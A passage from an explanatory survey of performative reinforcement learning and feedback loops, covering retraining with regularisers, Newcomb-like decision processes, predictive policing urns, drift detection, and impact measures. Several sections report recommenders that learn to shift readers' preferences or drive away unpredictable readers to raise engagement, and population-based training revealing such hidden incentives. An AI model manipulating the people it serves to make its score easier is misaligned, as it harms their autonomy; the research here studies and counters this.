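Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a) − (λ/2) × Σ d(s, a)²

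The second term, called a regulariser, is smallest when the agent spreads its choices evenly. It makes the policy shift gradually as rewards change, instead of jumping to whichever action currently has the highest reward. In the van example, the split swings to the opposite side of even each round, and its distance from even is the previous distance divided by λ. With λ = 2, the share taking the bridge goes from 100% to 25%, 62.5% and 43.75%, and eventually settles at 50%. With λ below 1, the swings grow until all the vans move together again.

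The convergence theorem also has a sensitivity condition. If two occupancy measures differ by some distance, the rewards they produce may differ by at most ε_r times that distance, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times. This excludes a city that closes the bridge to the firm as soon as 60% of its vans use it. With S states, retraining then converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

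λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

For the robot with a mechanic, there is one state, ε_p is zero, and ε_r is about 4.5. If we set γ to 0, so that each day counts by itself, the theorem requires λ to be above 109.

| λ | Share of days the robot ends up running | Daily payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 67% | 6.22 |
| 109 | 51% | 6.73 |

The penalty raises the payoff here only because it pushes the robot towards an even split, which happens to be better than constant running. The learner still doesn't account for the wear it causes, and if running did no damage, the same penalty would lower the robot's payoff by almost 1 a day. Agents that look ahead also need a much larger λ for the same sensitivity, because of the factor (1 − γ)⁴. At γ = 0.9, it must be 10,000 times larger.

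Mandal and colleagues prove that, for a suitable λ, the shortfall from the performatively optimal policy approaches zero as the sensitivity does. For small sensitivities, their bound shrinks as ε^(2/3), where ε is the larger of ε_r and ε_p, so reducing ε to an eighth of its value reduces the bound to a quarter. But the bound also contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^(14/3), which is about 46,000 at γ = 0.9. It is therefore informative only when the policy barely affects the environment, and ignoring the effect does little harm in that case.

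The experiments used a grid on which one agent steers towards a goal while others can accept a small penalty to vote for a different direction. After each deployment, the other agents adjusted to the new policy. With λ = 1, the retrained policy failed to settle when the other agents responded very sharply to small differences in value. When they responded more gently, it settled only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it settle faster. The policy also settled when the learner took one small step per round instead of fully optimising, but it diverged when the steps were large. The experiments mainly tracked how much the policy changed between rounds, so they don't show how far its reward fell short of the optimum.

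### Slow responses, many states and false data

People usually need time to get used to a new system, so a policy's effects can appear gradually. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies environments whose rules depend on both the latest policy and the previous round's rules. Suppose the condition of the robot's motors moves halfway each week towards the one the current policy would eventually produce. After a switch from walking to running, payoffs fall to 75%, 62.5% and 56% of their original level in the first three weeks, on the way to 50%. An engineer who retrains the policy every week always uses data from a robot that is still changing.

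Rank and colleagues compare three schedules:

| Method | Retrains | Uses data from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | every round | the latest round |
| Delayed retraining | every k rounds | the latest round |
| Mixed delayed retraining | every k rounds | all k rounds, with more from later ones |

With k = 3, the mixed method might use 100, 110 and 121 samples from successive rounds, so no round has to supply more than 37% of the total. This helps when each deployment produces little data. The older samples are somewhat out of date, but the more slowly the environment changes, the less this matters. Waiting can also allow a smaller λ. With limited data, repeated retraining needs a larger λ the more strongly the environment depends on its own past. For the two delayed methods, the λ needed depends instead on how strongly the environment responds to the new policy in a single round, and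 that response may be much weaker than the dependence on the past.

In a version of the grid experiment, the responding agent moved either 50% or 15% of the way towards its new behaviour in each round. Averaged over 20 trials, mixed delayed retraining settled fastest in both cases, although it retrained only every third round. Rank and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of samples used to train each new policy. They compared each run with the average of its own last ten occupancy measures, so a run that settled quickly on a poor policy would also have scored well.

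Their theory assumes that the influence of the past fades, so deploying one policy for long enough always leads to the same environment. RoboToy violates this assumption because its motors never recover.

Listing every state separately is impractical for a recommender with millions of users. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) instead describes each combination of state and action by a limited number of features, such as a song's tempo and a listener's age, and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The amount of data the method needs then depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

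For an ordinary list of states, their result lowers the required λ by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³, which is a million for 100 states and γ = 0.9. Their bound on the shortfall from the optimum also shrinks in proportion to the sensitivity when the sensitivity is small. However, the result holds only if the transitions respond very weakly to the policy, whatever the value of λ. In this example, their formulas require the sensitivity of the transitions to be below about 0.000009.

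False data are another problem, since people can create fake accounts to mislead a recommender. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) let an adversary replace a fraction of the rewards and next states in each batch. Where false rewards could distort the learner's calculations, their method finds the median of the values, discards those furthest from it and averages the rest. If nine measurements of a payoff are 5 and a false one is 95, the average is 14, but it falls to 5 once the 95 is discarded. The method requires a rough estimate of the fraction of data that is false.

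Pollatos and colleagues compared trimmed averaging with ordinary averaging on an 8 × 8 grid where the reward for a square fell as the agent visited it more often. With 1% of the data false, ordinary averaging made the policy fluctuate from round to round, and larger false rewards made it fluctuate more. The size of the false rewards hardly affected trimmed averaging, but both methods got worse as the fraction of false data rose. In theory, the error caused by false data grows with the square root of that fraction, so four times as much false data doubles the error it causes.

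### Measuring the effect of a change in policy

Cleaner data or a better retraining schedule would not help the robot that always runs, because a stable policy is the wrong target. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) aim for the performatively optimal policy instead. Their method changes the policy slightly, lets the environment respond, and measures the return.

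Suppose the robot with a mechanic runs on half of all days. Its motors are at 75%, so the reward is 7.5 for running and 6 for walking, and retraining would make it run more. Chen and Huang's method would instead deploy one policy that runs on 51% of days and another that runs on 49%. The first gets a reward of 6.72 a day and the second gets 6.78, so the method moves the robot towards walking.

With many states and actions, each step of the algorithm works as follows:

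1. Draw N random directions u, each of which shifts some probability between actions.
2. For every direction, evaluate the current policy π with a small shift of size δ added and with the same shift subtracted, each in the environment it produces.
3. Estimate the slope of the return as S(A − 1)/(2Nδ) × Σ [V(π + δu) − V(π − δu)] × u, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and V is the return.
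4. In each state, find the action that the estimate favours most, and move the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards choosing it almost always.

The algorithm is called zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe. "Zeroth-order" means that it uses only measured returns, without a formula for how the environment responds. Frank-Wolfe is the standard name for the last step. The policy always keeps some probability on every action so that it can shift in either direction.

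Chen and Huang prove that, under certain conditions, a policy is optimal if no small change would improve it, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a policy that is only locally optimal. Policies are judged here by their return plus a bonus for random behaviour, which is weighted by λ. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly, that every state receive enough visits under any policy, and that the bonus be strong enough compared with the environment's response.

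A strong bonus moves the target away from the policy with the highest return. For the robot with γ = 0, the theorem's condition requires λ to be about 26. At that value, the best policy with the bonus included runs on 47% of days and earns about 6.8. With λ = 0.5, the best policy runs on only 1.7% of days and earns 7.97. The method should find that policy too, because this example has only one peak, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

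This method needs many trials. The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error requires about 16 times as many evaluations. Chen and Huang's test had only five states and four actions, but it used 1,000 directions in each of 401 steps, with two evaluations per direction, for a total of 802,000. A simulator can do this in less than two hours. If each evaluation meant deploying a policy for one day, the test would take about 2,200 years. Permanent damage would also spoil the comparisons, since every trial with more running would lower the returns in later trials.

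In the test, the reward for an action equalled the probability that the policy would choose it. The starting policy chose each of the four actions a quarter of the time, so every action earned a reward of ¼. Retraining never changed this policy because no action looked better than another. A policy that always chose the same action in a given state would have earned a reward of 1. Chen and Huang's method found policies with a higher return, both with and without the bonus.

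The theorem's guarantee does not cover this test. Under the theorem's conditions, a policy is optimal if the slope of the return is zero in every direction, but the starting policy here has zero slope and is not optimal. The method could still move away from that policy because it moves by a fixed fraction towards whichever action the estimate favours, however small the difference. Its success suggests that it can work under weaker conditions than the proof requires, but the evidence comes from one small problem.

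### Newcomb-like decision processes

Retraining alternates between deployment and learning, but many learners update their estimates after every action. Bell and colleagues study such learners in what they call Newcomb-like decision processes, where transitions and rewards can depend directly on the policy. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

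In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the action it will draw from that policy. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, that choice pays 10p on average and taking both boxes pays 10p + 5. The policy's average payoff is 5 + 5p, so the agent should always take only the closed box and earn 10. But for any given p, taking both boxes pays 5 more. A learner that starts at p = ½ observes an average payoff of 5 for the closed box and 10 for both, so it takes both boxes more often and ends up earning 5. The robot made the same mistake when it switched from walking to running.

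A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that have the highest value when the environment responds to that policy. The term comes from philosophical decision theory, and the requirement is essentially equivalent to performative stability. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable one. The proof assumes that the learner increasingly picks the action with the highest estimated value and that its estimates become accurate. If some other action had a higher value, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would change its policy. Common methods such as Q-learning satisfy the second assumption if they keep trying every action, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment whose response varies continuously with the policy.

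A learner that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies. The actions it still chooses must be equally good, but an action it no longer tries may bring more reward. In Newcomb's problem, always taking only the closed box meets this condition. Exploration usually keeps a learner from settling on a poor policy, but in this problem it leads the learner away from the best one.

Some learners never settle on a policy. The delivery firm's choice between bridge and tunnel has the same structure as the Death in Damascus problem, in which a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects the man to be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner, which picks the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random choices, cannot settle on this mixture because it always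 favours one city. A softmax learner gives actions with higher estimated values higher probabilities, and favours them more strongly over time. In simulations of an uneven version of the problem, it reliably found the right mixture if this shift happened slowly enough.

Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would be optimal because every round would be a draw, whereas choosing evenly among the three moves loses 3 per round on average. But a learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper wins and switches to it, then switches to scissors, and so on. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, these cycles kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that such learners never settle in this game, and they prove that softmax learners fail to converge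 in a different problem.

As a possible remedy, they mention methods that predict the value of a whole policy instead of each action. Chen and Huang's trials of slightly different policies follow the same principle.

### Choosing for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research, also evaluates whole policies. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses may not fully describe the world. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built such an agent for simple choices with no changing state (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

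The agent was tested on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is sometimes wrong. The open box held $1, and the closed box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, always taking only the closed box earns 10α dollars on average, and always taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested, but its designers had given it both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It therefore had nothing to learn and no set of possibilities to apply its worst-case rule to. An ordinary agent that compared the expected returns of whole policies would have made the same choices.

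The worst-case rule did make a difference in a problem with two slot machines that paid out 70% and 30% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% machine also had a small chance of costing the player 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that started with different estimates of how likely a risky world was.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
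|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without estimating the danger, but a Bayesian agent with the right estimate did equally well. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 by being cautious, which is the loss from choosing the worse machine 99 times. In both kinds of world, the danger was present whatever the agent's policy, so this experiment tests caution and not whether an agent can recognise its own effects.

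Caution of this kind could stop an agent from discovering those effects. Suppose a RoboToy robot knows that its returns fall by 5% a day when it runs every day, but has no estimate of how likely it is that running, rather than age, causes the decline. Over 30 days, always running earns 157 in either case. Always walking earns 240 if running causes the decline but only 126 if age does, so the worst-case rule selects running. The rule also rejects walking for one day as a test, because the test loses 2 in the worst case, where age causes the decline. An agent that minimised its largest possible regret would take the test, since its regret from never testing could be 88.

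## Crime prediction and recommendation: systems that shape their own data

Retraining can go wrong even when the environment stays the same, because a system's decisions may determine what enters its data. Predictive policing software, for example, uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will occur, and police use the forecasts to plan patrols. Officers discover crime where they patrol, so the new records lead to more patrols in the same places.

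### Patrols and crime records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, red and black, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

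If the two districts have the same crime rate, an urn that starts with one red and one black ball can settle on any division of patrols between 0% and 100%, with every division equally likely. A few early discoveries in one district make later patrols there more likely, and those patrols lead to more discoveries. If the urn starts with hundreds of balls, the division stays close to the initial one. The records don't show that the crime rates are equal in either case.

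Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two districts' crime rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, all the patrols eventually go to the district with more crime. This can take a very long time. If both districts start with equal records and add new ones at their average rates, the busier district gets three quarters of the patrols only after the other district's records have grown to about 59,000 times their starting number.

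The loop runs much faster if old records expire, as they do in PredPol, a commercial policing system. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, that started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Using estimates of drug use, they assumed that an officer would discover 3.69 crimes a day in the first district and 2.82 in the second. If patrols were assigned in proportion to crime, they would go to the first district on 57% of days. To model expiry, they gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The following figures show how such an urn changes on average, with and without expiry, ignoring random variation.

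| Time | First district's share of patrols, records kept | First district's share, 1% of records expire daily |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 62% | 62% |
| 1 year | 66% | 76% |
| 1,000 days | 70% | 94% |
| 10 years | 76% | almost 100% |

Crimes that residents report enter the records no matter where the officer is. If these reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the first district's share settles at 60%, much closer to the correct 57%. Assuming that the reports reflect the true rates is generous, because people report crime more readily in some areas than in others.

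In all these calculations, the crime rates stay constant and only the records change, whereas RoboToy's motors wore out. A police department that learned the true rates could correct its patrols the next day, but it could not undo the arrests it had already made. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) illustrates the same loop in simulations of Baltimore, in which police covered the neighbourhoods less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

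### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding some of the discovered crimes. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. If 90% of the balls are red, the officer patrols the red district nine times as often, but records only 10% of the crimes discovered there, compared with 90% in the black district. These effects cancel because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, so the urn gains balls of each colour in proportion to the true crime rates. One could also record every crime but give it less weight the more often its district is patrolled, which is the principle behind the importance weights in OPEN.

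The researchers applied the same filter to PredPol's input without changing the software. In 300 one-year simulations, the forecasts were still noisy but now fluctuated around the correct ratio.

Like OPEN, the correction needs data on every option, so patrols must be partly random. The simulation chose a district at random, with probability proportional to its forecast, but PredPol's users send officers each day to the places with the highest forecasts. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one district, the filtered records will still overstate its crime.

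### Testing whether predictions change outcomes

A lender's data can mislead in the same way as the police records, but lending can also change the borrowers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of research on such effects, describes both problems. A bank that learns only from the loans it approved has a selective record, and if it charges risky applicants more interest, it may cause the defaults it predicted. Reweighting can help with the selective record, but to tell whether the interest rate caused a default, the bank needs to know what would have happened at a lower rate.

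Engineers call any change in the process that generates a system's data concept drift. Drift caused by the system's own predictions is performative drift, a form of active non-stationarity. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, present a method for detecting it, which they call CheckerBoard. For a bank, it could work as follows:

1. For 1,000 applications, approve everyone with a low income and refuse everyone with a high one.
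2. For the next 1,000, do the reverse, and keep alternating.
3. Compare the first and last 100 applications in each period to see how the mix of applicants changed.
4. Test whether the changes differ between the cases the rule classified correctly and those it classified incorrectly.

If approvals attract similar applicants, the group the bank currently approves should grow, and whenever the bank switches its rule, the newly approved group should start growing instead. A recession might also bring in more applicants with low incomes, but that increase would not track the bank's rule changes.

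The method requires the bank to deliberately give many applicants the wrong answer. It also confuses the two causes if an outside change moves applicants between income groups within a period. In simulations without performative drift, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the test's significance threshold at 1%. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, because there were too few fraud cases to compare.

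Detection also depends on timing. CheckerBoard detected the drift less often when an ordinary classifier handled a quarter of the cases, because the classifier soon drove the population into a stable state and left no further change to detect. The robot with a mechanic would pose the same problem once it had settled on running every day.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two conventional detectors on performative drift. One raises an alarm when a model's errors increase. It failed in every case because the feedback often made the predictions more accurate. The other monitors the model's inputs. It reliably detected the drift when the classifier was causing it, but could not distinguish it from drift with an outside cause.

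A simpler experiment can test whether a prediction affects the person it concerns. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case by coin toss and compare the outcomes. The coin toss is necessary because a good classifier puts different kinds of people in its two groups, so borrowers it labels risky would default more often even if the label had no effect.

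If the outcome occurs with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The bank would need 98 applicants per group to detect a rise in defaults from 10% to 20%, and about 7,200 per group to detect a rise from 10% to 11%. At these sample sizes, the average result would fall exactly on the threshold of significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it in 80% of trials would take roughly twice as many applicants.

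Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position affected clicks on men's items but had no detectable effect on clicks on women's items. The effect for men's items was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This shows that a recommender's layout can influence clicks, but not that it changes what people want to buy later. The test measures one outcome per prediction, so it would miss a change in taste that develops over months.

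*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that some systems already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy, and that this randomness can help identify the effect of a prediction if the company kept a record of what it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, calls the difficulty of identifying these effects from ordinary records an important practical obstacle. Its examples include warnings that a student may drop out. Schools send these warnings to the students already most at risk, so even if the warnings prevent dropouts, a simple comparison with other students could make the warnings look harmful.

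### Dividing drift by its cause

Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, defines endogenous drift in terms of a rule that produces the next state of the environment:

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, uₜ, ηₜ)

Here θ describes the process that generates the data, u is the learner's action, and η is outside influences. If F depends on u, the drift is endogenous. The outside part of the drift is how far the environment would have moved if u were zero, and the learner's part is roughly the further movement caused by its action. Zaichyk measures both by how easily data could distinguish the old process from the new one.

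Suppose the approach of summer raises a listener's preferred tempo by 1 beat per minute in one month, while a recommender's choice of slow songs lowers it by 3. The preference falls by 2, but the drift budget adds the sizes of the two changes, for a total of 4 if we measure distance in beats per minute. Zaichyk proves that, with a total budget of C over T steps, the gap between a learner's measured performance and its performance one step later is at most of the order of 1/√T + C/T. The bound treats both causes alike, so an engineer could use it to judge how soon recent results will go out of date without knowing which cause produced the drift.

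To divide the budget by cause, the engineer must know what would have happened without the action. Zaichyk also proves that it may be impossible to tell from a record of the learner's losses which path the environment took, and concludes that the record alone does not explain the losses. The proof uses only paths that the learner's actions produce, so it does not directly show that outside drift and self-caused drift can look identical. The example of the robot that ran every day shows this more simply.

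*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "endogenous drift" in a different sense, for any change in how one variable affects another, whatever the cause. By that definition, the drift in the Rusting Pendulum is endogenous, even though the agent does not cause it.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find where a change began. Engineers map which variables affect which, from the customers through the data pipeline to the final decisions. When a variable shifts, they check whether its causes shifted too. In one example, a model that ranks promotional offers starts producing different rankings because another team has changed the rule for which customers to contact. The model now ranks offers for a different group, even though the customer base is the same. The method works without deliberate mistakes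 but depends on a correct map. If the map leaves out the true cause, the search can end in "cannot determine".

### Absent, hidden and revealed incentives

A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its readers, or by changing its readership so that clicks become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. The change may be welcome, as when a good collision warning makes collisions rarer.

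They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score, and absent if not. A present incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise.

If some readers are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones. The incentive may stay hidden if the recommender learns only from whether each prediction was right. But if the company runs several recommenders for a month and copies the most accurate one, it may select one that drove readers away. This reveals the incentive, even though the measure of success hasn't changed.

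Krueger and colleagues built two small problems, or unit tests, to check whether a training method reveals such an incentive.

In the supervised learning test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each number is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be 0 on the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the program's expected error on the current step and lowers its expected error on the next step by the first number's whole variance. A program that predicts above 0.5 fails the test because it has made the task easier instead of predicting better.

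In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot see. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. The designers set the discount factor to zero so that the agent maximizes only the current reward. It passes the test by defecting, even though this lowers its average reward.

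### How training reveals an incentive

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Many failures occurred when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. If one learner in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates and another always defects, the cooperator earns 0 a round and the defector −½, so the method copies the cooperator. Each learner still updates using only the current reward, but the selection between learners favours behaviour that raises later rewards.

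Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and with shorter intervals between selections, which allow more rounds of selection. They occurred even when selection followed every step and considered only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so receives a higher reward.

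Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed without any selection. In three of five runs with the discount factor at zero, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The reward table suggests how this can happen. While the agent cooperates, it receives 0, but an occasional random defection brings ½, so defecting eventually looks better and the agent switches to it. After the first round of defecting, each further defection brings −½, so the agent's estimate for defecting soon falls and it goes back to cooperating. The agent cannot see its previous move, so it credits the current move with a reward that partly depends on the previous one.

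The same misattribution kept the tracking learner running in RoboToy, but here it has the opposite effect. The agent earns more than it would if it judged each move correctly, and its designers count that as a failure.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with several types of reader and article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the reader will click. At every step, a reader arrives, and the recommender chooses which type of article to put at the top. The reader becomes more interested in that type of article, and more or less loyal to the service depending on how interesting the top article was. Loyal readers return more often.

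The researchers built the simulation so that the audience changed under every training method. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster too. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

More accurate recommenders might change their audience more just because they choose articles better, so the researchers also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused larger shifts than the others, but at low accuracy they caused smaller ones. This supports the explanation that selection had revealed an incentive to change the audience, though only in a simulation whose rules made the audience easy to change.

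### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping to hide the incentive again. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners and moved each learner to the next copy after every step, so that the results of its action would affect a different learner.

If a cooperator and a defector in the prisoner's dilemma trade places every round, the cooperator always arrives where the other has just defected and earns −1, while the defector always arrives where the other has just cooperated and earns ½. Selection then copies the defector. In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten learners and selection followed every step.

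Swapping did not work well in the news simulation. One likely reason is that a recommender there gives up nothing to change its audience. A cooperator gives up ½ now for a later gain, and swapping gives that gain to another learner. A news recommender changes its readers just by showing them articles they like, which it would do even if swapping kept it from benefiting from the change. If all the recommenders push readers in similar directions, each one also receives an audience that the others have already made more predictable.

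### Leaving the effect out of the objective

Making the learner account for its own effect was the remedy for RoboToy, but it may be harmful in a recommender. Worn motors lower the robot's reward, so a robot that accounts for wear will limit it. A recommender's reward may count only clicks, and people whose interests have narrowed may click more. A recommender that accounts for its effect on people can then increase its reward by narrowing their interests. The performatively optimal policy would have kept the robot with a mechanic walking, but for such a recommender it could be the policy that makes the audience most predictable.

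Designers may therefore want to know how their recommender affects people without rewarding it for the effect. Krueger and colleagues favour managing incentives in this way because nobody can list and penalise every undesirable means of raising a score. They argue that giving a recommender no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than giving it an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

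The news simulation shows the weakness of this approach, since readers changed even under ordinary training. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that designers should estimate such changes before they release a recommender, and perhaps penalise them. Their method trains a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how those people's preferences would change under a new recommender.

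They judge the result by scoring the items a person chooses against three sets of preferences: the person's current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Preferences and items are represented as arrows, and an item scores highest when its arrow points the same way as the person's preferences. Suppose a recommender turns somebody's preferences from 130° to 270° and then offers an item at 270°. With arrows of length 1, the item scores 1 by the current preferences but −0.77 by the initial ones, so a system that measured only current engagement would give the recommendation the highest possible score.

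The experiment used simulated people whose preferences started near 130° and who behaved most predictably near 270°. Some recommenders maximised immediate engagement, and others used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The penalised versions weighted all three scores equally.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
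|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement by leading people to items they would originally have disliked. The short-term recommender moved people in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty to the long-term recommender largely prevented the shift, but reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might not accept.

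Carroll and colleagues trained these recommenders directly on the simulated people. The penalty also worked when they used the neural network's imitation of those people instead. The three scores added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network's estimate of the second total was 7.17, which was low enough to show that the unpenalised recommender was worse but was more than twice the actual total. This recommender also did more damage than the unpenalised one trained directly on the simulated people, whose total was 6.33. A company that builds such a network to prevent manipulation could therefore also use it to train a manipulative recommender.

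Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real people's preferences may develop quite differently. Their method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. They acknowledge that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes. For example, someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has moved away from their initial preferences but may be glad of the change. Krueger and colleagues raise a similar objection to rewarding a system for keeping people as they are.

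*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this problem more generally by extending the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change, sometimes because of the AI system's actions. The same event can then be good by the person's old standards and bad by the new ones. The paper compares eight ways of defining what the system should aim for, including some in current use, and finds that each may allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

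### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Even an action outside a recommender's control can change what the recommender learns. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report a large field experiment in which a short-video platform showed people a sleep reminder to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended.

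Their explanation is that the campaign made the recommender explore by showing people content they would not normally have seen. People's responses showed strong demand for it, and the recommender updated its policy, which changed what it showed them from then on. By this account, the campaign revealed an interest that people already had, so the experiment is not evidence that the recommender changed their tastes. As with the police records, new data can redirect a system without any change in what it is built to predict.

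Luo and colleagues point out that platforms usually evaluate such measures as fixed nudges and ignore what the recommender learns from people's responses. A trial that ends before the recommender updates could miss the lasting effect. A longer trial would still need to track which videos the recommender chose afterwards, or its designers might attribute the extra viewing to the reminder alone.

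## Measuring an agent's effect against what would have happened otherwise

Carroll and colleagues penalized their recommender for one kind of change, a shift in people's preferences. Alignment researchers have also looked for a penalty, called an impact measure, that is general enough to protect things an agent's designers forgot to mention. The penalty applies as soon as the agent acts, so the agent doesn't have to infer from later drops in reward that it caused the damage.

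Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward for each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state. d measures how far sₜ₊₁ departs from s′ₜ₊₁, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot crossing a room would walk around a vase, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. A robot making an omelette would still break the eggs, because it cannot earn the reward otherwise.

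### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

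R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, R is lower the more steps it takes to get there. If time doesn't matter, R is the probability of ever reaching x under the best policy.

Suppose a robot's motors start at 100% of their strength. Every day they lose 1% of their current strength to corrosion, and a further 5% if the robot runs. Walking does no damage. If each level of strength is a state, the robot can reach any lower level but no higher one. When a run leaves the motors at 94% and the baseline is 99%, the robot has lost access to 5% of the levels, so relative reachability is 0.05.

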